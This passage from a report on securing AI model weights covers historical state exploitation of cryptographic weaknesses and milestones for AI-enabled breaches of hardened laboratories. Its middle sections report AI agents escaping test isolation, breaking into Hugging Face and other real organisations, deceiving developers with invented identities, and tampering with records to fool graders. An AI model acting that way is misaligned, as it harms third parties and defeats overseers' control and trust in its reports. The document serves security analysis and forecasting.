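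Open-weight models reduce a state's motive for theft by giving it a better substitute, but they also give it a tool for breaking in. They reduce the motive least where a laboratory has an internal model well ahead of anything it sells, because outsiders can't get that model's answers to distil and no open model yet matches it.

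## How long states have taken to exploit known cryptographic weaknesses

States rarely reveal how quickly they turn a new technique into an attack. In cryptography, this delay can sometimes be estimated, because researchers publish weaknesses in encryption and signatures on known dates, and a few of the attacks that followed have become public. These cases give some idea of how long a laboratory has between learning of a weakness and facing a state that uses it.

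A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and finding one should be practically impossible. A digital signature proves who issued a file, but the signer normally signs only the fingerprint. An attacker who can make a harmless file collide with a malicious one can therefore get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the malicious one. Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others may be tapping.

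| Weakness | Published | Practical demonstration | Known state use | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 (hash function) | August 2004 | Forged certificate, December 2008 | Flame malware: certificate of February 2010, discovered May 2012 | Barred for certification authorities in Microsoft's programme from January 2009; a forgotten use lasted until June 2012 |
| SHA-1 (hash function) | 2005, in theory | Collision in 2017; a more flexible attack in 2020 | None known | Deprecated for new signatures in 2011; all protective uses due to end by 31 December 2030 |
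| 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman (key exchange) | May 2015 | None public at full size | Inferred from documents leaked before publication | Still common in 2015 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (random number generator) | August 2007 | 2014, with researchers' own constants | Suspected: Juniper firewalls altered in 2012, disclosed December 2015 | Withdrawn as a US standard in 2014 |

### MD5 and the Flame malware

*Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2004) presented the first MD5 collisions. In *MD5 collisions?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list that day, Rescorla (2004) reported the researchers' claim that the first collision had taken about an hour to compute and later ones between 15 seconds and five minutes. But the colliding files could differ only in short stretches of random-looking data, which made a useful forgery difficult.

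Researchers removed the most important of these limits in 2007, according to CWI (2012), the Dutch institute where some of them worked. On 30 December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008) that they had forged the certificate of a certification authority, one of the organisations that vouch for secure websites. Many authorities had already stopped using MD5, but the few still using it put every website at risk, because browsers trusted every authority.

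Microsoft barred the certificate authorities in its programme from using MD5 signatures from 15 January 2009, but overlooked its own remote desktop licensing service, which still signed certificates with MD5. An attacker used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate, valid from 19 February 2010, that made software look like Microsoft's own. The spy malware Flame used this certificate to spread as a Windows update. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how the company then revoked every certificate connected with the service. On older versions of Windows, an attacker could have signed malware with an ordinary licensing certificate, without a collision.

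Flame exploited the weakness five and a half years after the first collision, but less than 14 months after the public forgery and about eight months after the CWI researchers released their attack software in June 2009. The attacker may not have waited for any of these, because Flame used an unpublished variant of the attack, and CWI thought its development could have begun before June 2009.

The forged certificate is strong evidence of the attack, but not of who carried it out. Malware analysts were nearly certain that a state had built Flame, and the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that it was a joint American-Israeli operation.

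CWI at first credited Flame's designers with "world-class cryptanalysis". *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, a later reconstruction by Fillinger and Stevens, found that the attack took considerable expertise but showed no sign of superior techniques. Each collision took roughly 40,000 core-hours, about 27 times the computation of the best published method. A university group could produce one in three days with about 560 processor cores. The designers apparently wanted an attack that worked and did not spend time making it efficient.

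### SHA-1: twelve years from theory to a collision

A team led by Wang published a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005 that needed about 2⁶⁹ operations, far too many to carry out. By 2013, better mathematics had cut the estimate to 2⁶¹, a 256-fold reduction. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues produced a collision in *The first collision for full SHA-1* (2017), using about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-chip time, spread over several data centres. Leurent and Peyrin (2020) then carried out the more flexible type of attack that Flame's designers had needed for MD5. They spent $75,000 and estimated that a more efficient repeat would cost $45,000.

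A state could have paid for a collision earlier. Stevens and colleagues cite Schneier's 2012 estimate that one would cost about $700,000 by 2015, well within the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state operation. The absence of known state use may mean that states had easier ways in or that nobody caught them.

Defenders were slow to act despite plenty of warning. NIST, the US standards agency, deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 but does not plan to end its last protective uses until 31 December 2030, 25 years after the theoretical attack. Many companies saw little reason to hurry while nobody had produced a collision. A lower estimate of the attack's cost in 2015 persuaded them more than ten years of theory had, and the industry's certificate forum soon dropped a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates.

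### Diffie-Hellman: a lag that may have been negative

Diffie-Hellman key exchange relies on a large prime number, which many servers can share. An attacker who completes one enormous computation for a given prime can then break individual connections that use it with little further computation. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed that the method was less secure in practice than most people believed. They broke deliberately weakened "export-grade" connections but could only estimate the cost of breaking the common 1024-bit version. A machine that could crack one such prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars, according to an extract from their summary in Seenthis' *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*.

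A state could plausibly spend that much on a top-priority operation, and the reward would be large. About two-thirds of the servers for one common type of VPN (an encrypted link between networks) used the same 1024-bit prime, according to Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015).

Nobody has documented that a state built such a machine, but NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked and Der Spiegel published in 2014 suggest that the agency could decrypt VPN traffic on a large scale. The technical details in the slides match this attack. If the NSA did build one, it was using the weakness before the researchers described it, so the lag was negative.

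The NSA had recommended moving to elliptic-curve cryptography, which does not have this weakness. Freedom to Tinker (2015) explains that engineers tended to ignore such advice without a demonstration, and distrusted the agency because it had apparently tried to put back doors into cryptographic standards.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper

The best-known suspected back door is in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers may be able to work out the keys. In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could also hold a secret value that let them predict its output. In 2013, reports based on Snowden's documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted a back door, and NIST withdrew the generator the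 next year.

By then, an intruder had exploited the same weakness. In December 2015, the network company Juniper disclosed finding unauthorised code in its firewalls' operating system. Outside researchers traced part of it to 2012, when someone had replaced a Dual_EC constant, probably with one whose corresponding secret value they knew. That would have let them read VPN traffic passing through the firewalls. The intruder needed a way to alter Juniper's code, but no new mathematics. Press reports have blamed a Chinese state group, but the public technical evidence does not identify the intruder.

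### Why the real lags are probably shorter

Outsiders can date an attack only from the first evidence they find:

Observed lag = true lag + delay before the first datable evidence

An attack cannot be discovered before it happens, so the observed lag between a weakness becoming known and a state exploiting it is an upper limit on the true lag. If researchers had dated the attack on MD5 by Flame's discovery in 2012, the lag would have appeared more than two years longer. Using the date on Flame's forged certificate avoided that error, but an earlier forgery may have gone undiscovered.

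Some uses of a cryptographic weakness leave no evidence. An agency can tap a cable and decrypt the traffic elsewhere without changing anything on the victim's network. The cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote on Twitter that he would expect intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique by putting it into malware, according to Network Computing. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent techniques that states were willing to risk exposing.

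An average of observed lags could also be too short, because it excludes any published weaknesses that states never use. It would mean little anyway, because there is only one fairly well-dated attack, two inferred or disputed ones, and no known state exploitation of SHA-1.

### Which delays AI could shorten

The first MD5 collision took an hour to compute, so computing cost was never the obstacle. Researchers needed about three years of mathematics to make collisions flexible enough for a convincing forgery. After that, the attacker needed engineering skill and a system that still accepted MD5. Both mathematics and computing cost delayed attacks on SHA-1. For 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman, the main obstacle was probably the price of the machine, and at Juniper it was access.

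How much AI would have shortened the MD5 attack depends on which work it could have sped up. About 66 months passed between the first collision and Flame's certificate, the last 14 of them after the public forgery. If AI had done only the work of those 14 months ten times faster, the total would have fallen to about 53 months. Speeding up the roughly three years of mathematics by the same factor instead would have cut it to about 34 months.

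The evidence that AI can find flaws in cryptographic software is strong. When OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities in January 2026, the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all of them. Such a flaw can let an attacker bypass the mathematics, as the altered constant did at Juniper. A model reading code and certificates might also have found Microsoft's forgotten use of MD5 within days. Such a model could have helped defenders close the gap before 2010, or helped attackers find it sooner.

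Evidence that AI can break the underlying algorithms is much weaker. In work presented in 2025, researchers at Meta used machine learning to attack the mathematical problem behind some of the new quantum-resistant encryption, but they recovered secrets only from versions much easier than the standardized ones. Progress here would matter a great deal, because better mathematics also reduces the computation an attack needs, as the 256-fold saving on SHA-1 shows. A laboratory can't assume it would hear about such progress first, since a state that found a new attack with its own model would have good reason to keep it secret.

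AI will probably do less to speed up the replacement of old algorithms. It can find them and rewrite the code that uses them, but equipment owners still have to test, certify and install the new code, and some equipment cannot be updated at all.

### Signed code and links between sites

A weight enclave runs only signed code, so an attacker who can forge a signature may be able to run a program next to the weights. Flame shows that an old signing system can create this risk. A laboratory may use modern signatures everywhere else and still have one old service whose certificates its machines accept. The safest remedy is to make the enclave trust a single, separate source of signatures. Microsoft did something similar after Flame by moving the licensing service to its own chain of certificates, which Windows does not trust for other purposes. The new certificates still used SHA-1, which NIST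 had deprecated for signatures a year earlier.

The SL5 draft's paired encryption devices from different makers would probably have helped against the Juniper attack, which affected one company's products. They would have helped less against the attack on Diffie-Hellman if both devices had used the same 1024-bit prime. A laboratory therefore needs to check that the two devices do not share a weak algorithm or a source of random numbers.

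Thiergart and colleagues also require official validation for the encryptors, and prefer NSA-certified devices if the government will supply them. Validation catches many mistakes, but Dual_EC was an official standard. NIST (2022) will also let validated modules keep SHA-1 as an approved algorithm until the end of 2030. The draft also requires traffic leaving an enclave's secure area to run through protected cabling even when it is encrypted, a physical safeguard that does not depend on the algorithm.

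### Attacks on confidential-computing hardware

In autumn 2025, academic teams published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip uses it. Between them, the attacks defeated protections on Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than about $1,000. TEE.fail also recovered keys that a processor uses to prove it is genuine, and showed that this could undermine the same kind of proof for Nvidia's AI chips.

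The attacks require physical access to the machine, which the manufacturers exclude from their threat models. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre, but not for a laboratory worried that a state has recruited a technician there. An attack that costs less than $1,000 in parts is within the budget RAND assigns to an amateur attacker, so access to the building is the main remaining barrier.

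No state is publicly known to have used these attacks, but Flame came only 14 months after the first public forgery. Replacing the hardware will take longer than that, because a software update cannot add protection that the memory hardware lacks. In the illustrative SL5 schedule, new accelerators arrive 33 months after the decision to build. Until then, a laboratory that uses confidential computing has to rely on guards, locked racks and vetted staff at every site with a copy of the weights, including rented sites.

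### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

A large enough quantum computer would break both Diffie-Hellman and the elliptic-curve methods that the NSA once recommended in its place. None exists yet, but a state can record encrypted traffic today and wait. A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca gives the condition for danger:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until a quantum computer can break it

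If a laboratory needs four years to replace its encryption and a suitable quantum computer arrives in ten, only data that must stay secret for more than six years is at risk.

Most model weights do not seem to meet that condition. If the cost of matching a model keeps falling about fourfold a year, weights that save a thief $3 billion in training costs today will save about $3 million after five years and less than $3,000 after ten. Recording them is a poor investment unless the quantum computer comes soon. Other traffic may keep its value much longer, such as customers' private conversations or personnel files that would help a state find someone to recruit.

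The SL5 draft reduces the risk further by requiring large transfers of weights between enclaves to be made on encrypted disks. A spy on the network then cannot record these transfers, and quantum computers threaten the encryption used for stored files much less than they threaten key exchange.

An attacker with a quantum computer could forge signatures for any machine that still trusts older signature methods, but would gain nothing from signatures recorded earlier. Under the SL5 draft, accelerators carry identity keys that may be built in during manufacture, which would make them hard to replace once the danger becomes clear. Chips ordered now may stay in service into the 2030s, so their designers have to choose quantum-resistant signatures before the design goes to the factory.

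Official deadlines fall within the same period. The NSA's rules require most new equipment for US national security systems to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and VPN equipment and routers to use them exclusively by 2030. NIST's 2024 draft plan deprecates the most common security strengths of today's public-key methods after 2030 and disallows the methods altogether after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations in 2025 to finish planning their migration by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and move the rest by 2035.

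These rules do not generally bind private laboratories. But a laboratory that starts its SL5 build-out now would finish in 2030 on the illustrative schedule, so it would avoid a second replacement by specifying quantum-resistant equipment from the start.

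## Signs that AI could breach a hardened laboratory

A laboratory has to judge whether a state can now use AI to break into it from partial signs, such as test results and breaches of other organisations. There will be no announcement like the published research that alerts defenders to a weakness in an algorithm. A hardened target is a network with current patches, isolation, monitoring and staff who respond to intrusions. The six milestones below are ordered roughly from weak evidence to strong.

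| Milestone | What it shows | What it leaves open | Reached by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes an attack on a simulated network without defenders | It can plan and carry out a long attack | Whether it would succeed if someone tried to stop it | Yes, in April |
| AI finds and exploits new flaws in maintained software | Installing every available patch does not keep it out | Whether it can turn one flaw into control of a network | Yes |
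| AI breaches real organisations | Its skills carry over from tests to live systems | How it would fare against better defences | Yes, from April |
| AI stays undetected against active defenders | A laboratory cannot rely on its monitoring | Whether it can reach machines with no outside connection | Not shown against a capable security team |
| AI crosses into or out of an isolated network | Isolation alone does not protect the weights | Whether it can do so reliably | Only where a shared service linked the two sides |
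| AI repeats all this at a cost a state would accept | A state can plan on success | Whether it can also get past guards and tampering checks | Not shown |

A state could succeed before AI reaches every milestone, because its own operators can do the parts that AI cannot.

### Attacks in simulations

After Mythos Preview's success in April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, partly because the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. When a state attacks a laboratory, a single alarm can end an operation that took years to prepare. The later success on a better protected range, which also had no security staff, is further evidence of attacking skill but little evidence of stealth.

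In September, AISI reported on a different kind of simulation, which tested whether a model would attack targets outside its assigned task. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

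Laboratories run a lot of outside code, so this is a plausible way into one. The result also suggests that a model can do some of the work of deceiving people, which the network ranges do not test. But everything in the test was simulated, and real developers may be harder to fool. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

The 29.2 per cent is also a poor estimate of an attacker's success rate, because it combines the model's ability with its tendency to attack without being asked. A state would order the attack, so its success rate could be much higher.

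### New flaws and OpenAI's Critical rating

Irregular tests whether AI models can find and exploit new flaws in real, current software and hardware, with none planted for the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database program that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines hostile code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw.

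OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In expert-led assessments, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two zero-days.

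These results are strong evidence that AI can supply the zero-day chains that Anthropic says it cannot yet stop, but weak evidence that AI can use them inside a monitored laboratory without getting caught. A browser has no security team watching it, and breaking one is only part of taking over an organisation's network. The Critical rating is also OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to exaggerate, because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, but a Critical rating also advertises a powerful product.

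### Real organisations

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber test that should have stayed inside OpenAI. They were looking for the test's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to a summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026).

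The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's incident report. They went from one foothold to administrative control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI describes the production systems they attacked as hardened, but "moderately protected" seems fairer for Hugging Face, because the agents started with logins that users had left exposed on the internet, and the company's servers have to process files uploaded by strangers. A weight enclave would run only signed code and accept nothing from the public, so the breach is better evidence about the ordinary systems around an enclave than about the enclave itself.

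The nearest public case to an AI-run breach of a frontier laboratory happened at OpenAI. On 19 July, AI agents gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. They had started inside the network, so their position was more like a disloyal contractor's than an outside attacker's. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, and control of a testing cluster is not the same as access to the weights.

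The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The resulting report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorised access to three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, so the targets were poorly hardened at least at those points. One of the three organisations was a security company. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, and most runs never touched a real one, so six in 141,006 is not a success rate.

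Other cases are harder to classify. Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, but it doesn't report how well the portal was protected. In its *Incident Report*, AISI disclosed a similar failure in which agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

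### Detection and isolation

Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. AI can evidently go undetected in an organisation that is not watching closely, but no public case shows it evading a capable team that was watching.

OpenAI failed to stop its agents mostly because it did not act on what it saw. An internal team observed forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service and shut it down. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI learned the full extent only after another alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the internal team first observed the access.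 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that the company had missed several chances to act.

The agents sometimes tampered with their own records to fool the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. A state would tell its agents to hide from the security team, so it is only mildly reassuring that these agents were visible in July.

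In the July breach, the agents also escaped a test environment that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. They got out through a service the environment shared with systems that had outside access. An SL5 network would have no such outside connection, but the escape is still relevant because a thief with a foothold near the weights would also have to get data out. The agents did this with fairly small files. One private file they took was 731 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is nearly 1,400 times as large.

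### A price a state would pay

Computing costs for a simulated break-in have fallen to a few hundred dollars, but a state also has to count what it loses if the defender discovers the operation:

Cost per successful theft = (computing + chance of exposure × cost of exposure) ÷ chance of success

Suppose each attempt uses $1,000 of computing and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost the state $5 million in lost access and tools. A successful theft then costs about $10 million on average, which is RAND's ceiling for a standard state operation. Free computing would save only about $10,000 of that, while reducing the chance of exposure to 2 per cent would cut the total to about $1 million. For a hardened target, the cost milestone therefore depends mainly on stealth.

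Nobody has published a success rate for AI attacks on real, hardened organisations that the attacker deliberately chose. The real breaches of 2026 were by-products of tests, so they show that such attacks can happen but not how often a planned one would work.

### Milestones the public would not see

The public learned about most of these breaches because the company running the attacking model had records and chose to publish them. If a state had run the same models, it would hold the records, and at least two of Anthropic's three victims might still not know they had been breached. Only the attacker knows about an undetected attack, so the public can get evidence that AI can evade active defenders, cross into an isolated network or steal repeatedly at low cost only from an exercise, a leak or an attacker's later mistake.

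Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a laboratory's experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state stole a model in the past year, and that the public would have heard about one such theft in four. After a year without news, the chance is still:

(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) = 16 per cent

### Indirect signs

Governments and criminals buy exploits from brokers, and prices should fall if AI makes exploits plentiful. But prices could fall because states make their own exploits and stop buying, or rise because defenders use AI to remove the flaws that exploits rely on. A fall limited to the hardest targets, such as complete browser exploits, would be more informative than a general fall. The prices brokers publish are also offers rather than records of sales.

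The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in attacks is easier to interpret. It shrinks when attackers can quickly turn a published fix into an exploit. Britain's NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A laboratory that patches that fast is little more exposed when the interval shrinks. The measure also does not cover zero-days, which such a laboratory has most reason to fear.

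Incident reports bear more directly on whether AI could breach a hardened laboratory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The count depends on how hard developers look. Anthropic found all three of its breaches within two days of starting its review, although the earliest dated from April. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or check the investigations of the worst ones.

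Government red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers test a system, may be the best sign because the organisers know what the attackers did and what the defenders noticed. AISI's network ranges would be much more informative if a human security team defended them. An exercise against a real laboratory would be better still, even if the public learned only whether staff noticed the attack.

### False alarms and late alarms

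A model that reaches its goal by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks, so a high test score can be a false alarm. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. But taking the shortcut can itself require a dangerous skill. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents broke into the company while looking for answers to problems they couldn't solve. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

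A breach of a badly protected organisation can also cause a false alarm if people take it as proof that AI could breach a hardened one. Anthropic's three incidents are the clearest example.

Late alarms were more common in 2026. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that the institute had expected its hardest range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Engadget. Publication adds delay. Three months after OpenAI declared Astra Critical, AISI announced that the model had solved the range. A laboratory can see results for its own models sooner, but has to wait for news of its competitors' models.

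In a post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That prediction goes further than the evidence, since embarrassing accidents with weaker or less careful models are likely to continue. The prediction is more plausible for the strongest milestones, because a model that can evade a security team may leave no accident to investigate.

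### Warning time

A published milestone is a useful signal to start building only if a laboratory that starts then would finish before the first AI-enabled attack that could succeed. The table shows when SL5 would be working if a laboratory began the illustrative 42-month schedule at each event.

| Signal to start | Date public | SL5 working |
|---|---|---|
| First complete attack on an undefended range | April 2026 | October 2029 |
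| Breach of Hugging Face | July 2026 | January 2030 |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | September 2026 | March 2030 |
| Success on a better protected range | December 2026 | June 2030 |
| Proof that AI can evade a capable security team | Not yet seen | 42 months after the proof |

A laboratory that waited from April to December had much better evidence but eight fewer months to prepare. Waiting for proof that an AI can evade a capable security team would be far worse, because such an AI may already be able to steal from a laboratory, so the proof would give little or no warning.

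Official warnings may also come too late. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That is shorter than even the 28.5 months that SL5 might take with emergency priority and wide use of AI, although the warning concerned infrastructure operators rather than AI laboratories.

The later milestones are more useful to a laboratory that has already done the slow work. On the same schedule, it needs 36 months to reach SL5 after settling its design, 18 once its secure accelerators are ready for manufacture, and six once everything is installed and tested. OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from their first High cyber rating in February to Critical in September. If the next important jump came with similar warning, a laboratory with only the six-month switch to SL5 left could finish in time, while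 one that had only settled its design would be about 29 months late.

A false alarm also does more harm at some stages than at others. Settling requirements and vetting the first custodians costs little compared with building a shielded data centre, so a laboratory can reasonably begin both on the weak evidence it already has. Activating SL5 disrupts research and may take the best model off the market, so a laboratory could wait for stronger evidence before doing so, such as a red-team exercise in which AI gets past the laboratory's security staff.

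## Forecasts for defence and offence compared

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives dates for both defence and offence. It is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean expected China to steal one of the leading American developer's best models in early 2027, and that developer to be secure against top-priority state operations by December 2027.

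These dates come from a scenario in which AI progresses very fast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, although many details were individually unlikely. The team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to automate nearly all human work. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median estimate later by publication. Dean's supplement follows the branch in which the United States and China keep racing.

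### What Dean's levels and horizons mean

Dean turned RAND's scale into numerically defined weight security levels. A developer is at level 3, for example, if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 group that tries to steal its frontier model in under two months.

A 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC5 operation is a much stronger claim than RAND's cautiously worded description of SL5. But Dean's level is weaker in another way because of its two-month limit. RAND's OC5 attackers can work for years, yet under Dean's definition a theft that took them three months would not count against the developer.

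The limit also makes data transfer speed central. To take an 8-terabyte model in two months, a thief has to move 4 terabytes a month. (Dean's table gives 2.5 for December 2026, which doesn't fit his definition.) But if a compressed tenth of the model is enough, as RAND advised developers to assume, the thief would need to move only 0.4 terabytes a month.

For offence, Dean used a "hacking horizon", the task length at which an AI can do half of all hacking tasks without costing more than a top team of five professionals. Task length is the working time the team would need.

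| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security, leading US developer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight security, leading Chinese developer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hacking horizon, US | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Hacking horizon, China | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
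| Speed-up of US AI research | 1.05× | 1.3× | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |

Dean rated the protection of research secrets separately and expected it to lag. Limits on outgoing data don't stop an employee from memorising a kilobyte of crucial insight.

### Where the numbers come from

The horizons start from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag problems from four professional competitions. The fastest human team on each problem took between two minutes and 25 hours. Dean fitted an S-shaped curve to AI models' past scores and extended it, which gave scores of 80 per cent for December 2025 and 100 per cent for December 2026. He then divided the 25 hours by five to get a horizon of five hours, because competition problems always have a solution, whereas a team attacking a real network might have to try about five approaches before one worked.

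Cybench can't measure further progress once a model solves every problem, so Dean assumed that from then on hacking skill would grow in step with AI's contribution to AI research. Between December 2025 and December 2026, the forecast horizon doubles every 4.6 months, almost the same as the 4.7 months in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2027 it grows 40,000-fold, doubling every 24 days. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 200,000-hour task would occupy the team of five for a century. The forecast is an ordinary extrapolation up to 2026, but its figures for late 2027 are only as credible as the claim that AI research will run a thousand times faster by then.

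Dean had no comparable trend for defence and relied on judgement. He put the leading start-ups at level 2 in December 2024, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights. He expected them to reach level 3 in 2026, when their models would be valuable enough for the companies to restrict fast connections out of their data centres.

The forecast jump from level 3 to level 5 depends on a theft. In this scenario, China steals the leading model in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and a top-priority government effort brings the company to level 5 in about 12 months. If that effort began only after the theft, it would end in 2028, so the December date requires some of the work to be under way already. This fits Dean's description of the effort as only partly a response to the theft.

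Twelve months is also less than half of the 28.5 months in the illustrative SL5 schedule, which already assumes emergency priority and wide use of AI. Dean's company has help that no real laboratory has, including AI with superhuman security skills, and it cuts the number of people with access to its secrets from 2,000 to 100 within a year. But it would still have to do without new chips and buildings, or have ordered them long before the theft.

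### Two small polls

Dean checked some of his assumptions against anonymous polls at two AI security workshops.

| Statement | Result | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 78% agreed, 7% disagreed | 27, November 2024 |
| No company will reach SL5 without legal pressure and US government help | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed | 27, November 2024 |
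| If AI security were the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 would take under six months | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed | 27, November 2024 |
| Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size will meet SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% chance | 10, January 2025 |
| The US government would learn of a theft by a state in 2027 within a month | 46.9% chance | 10, January 2025 |
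| On learning that China had stolen a model that solves all of Cybench, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% chance | 10, January 2025 |

With only 27 answers, the sampling error is large. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of security specialists, the true share expecting a theft could be from about 59 to 89 per cent, and the share rejecting SL5 within six months from about 37 to 72 per cent. The sample was not random, and people who attend workshops on AI security may worry more about theft than their colleagues do.

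The polls broadly support the view that theft is likely and SL5 is hard to reach, but they don't support Dean's dates. His respondents gave less than even odds both to quick detection and to SL5 before 2028. He raised both estimates because AI progress and government involvement are faster in the scenario than his respondents would have assumed. He chose 12 months for the response partly because so few respondents expected one within six. Multiplying the two probabilities, 46.9 and 32.8 per cent, gives a 15 per cent chance that the government would both notice a theft within a month and reach SL5 within six. A 12-month response is more likely than that, but the poll did not include a question about one.

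### Offence in late 2026

Models have solved Cybench earlier than Dean forecast. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported a top score of 82 per cent in November 2025, just above Dean's forecast for December. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task, citing Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026). The April result came eight months earlier than Dean expected. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 problems, but it counted single attempts, while Dean allowed ten.

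Dean's forecast for the hacking horizon is harder to grade because nobody measures the horizon as he defined it. The closest study is by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models of early 2026 could do half of the tasks that take a human expert about three hours. With five times as many tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Dividing these figures by five, as Dean did for Cybench, gives between 37 minutes and about two hours. His forecast implies a little over an hour for February 2026, so it was roughly right.

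Such comparisons are rough. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a research note using five other benchmarks, put the 50 per cent horizon at six minutes in mid-2025, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon could not have reached three hours by early 2026, so much of the difference must come from the choice of tasks and testing methods.

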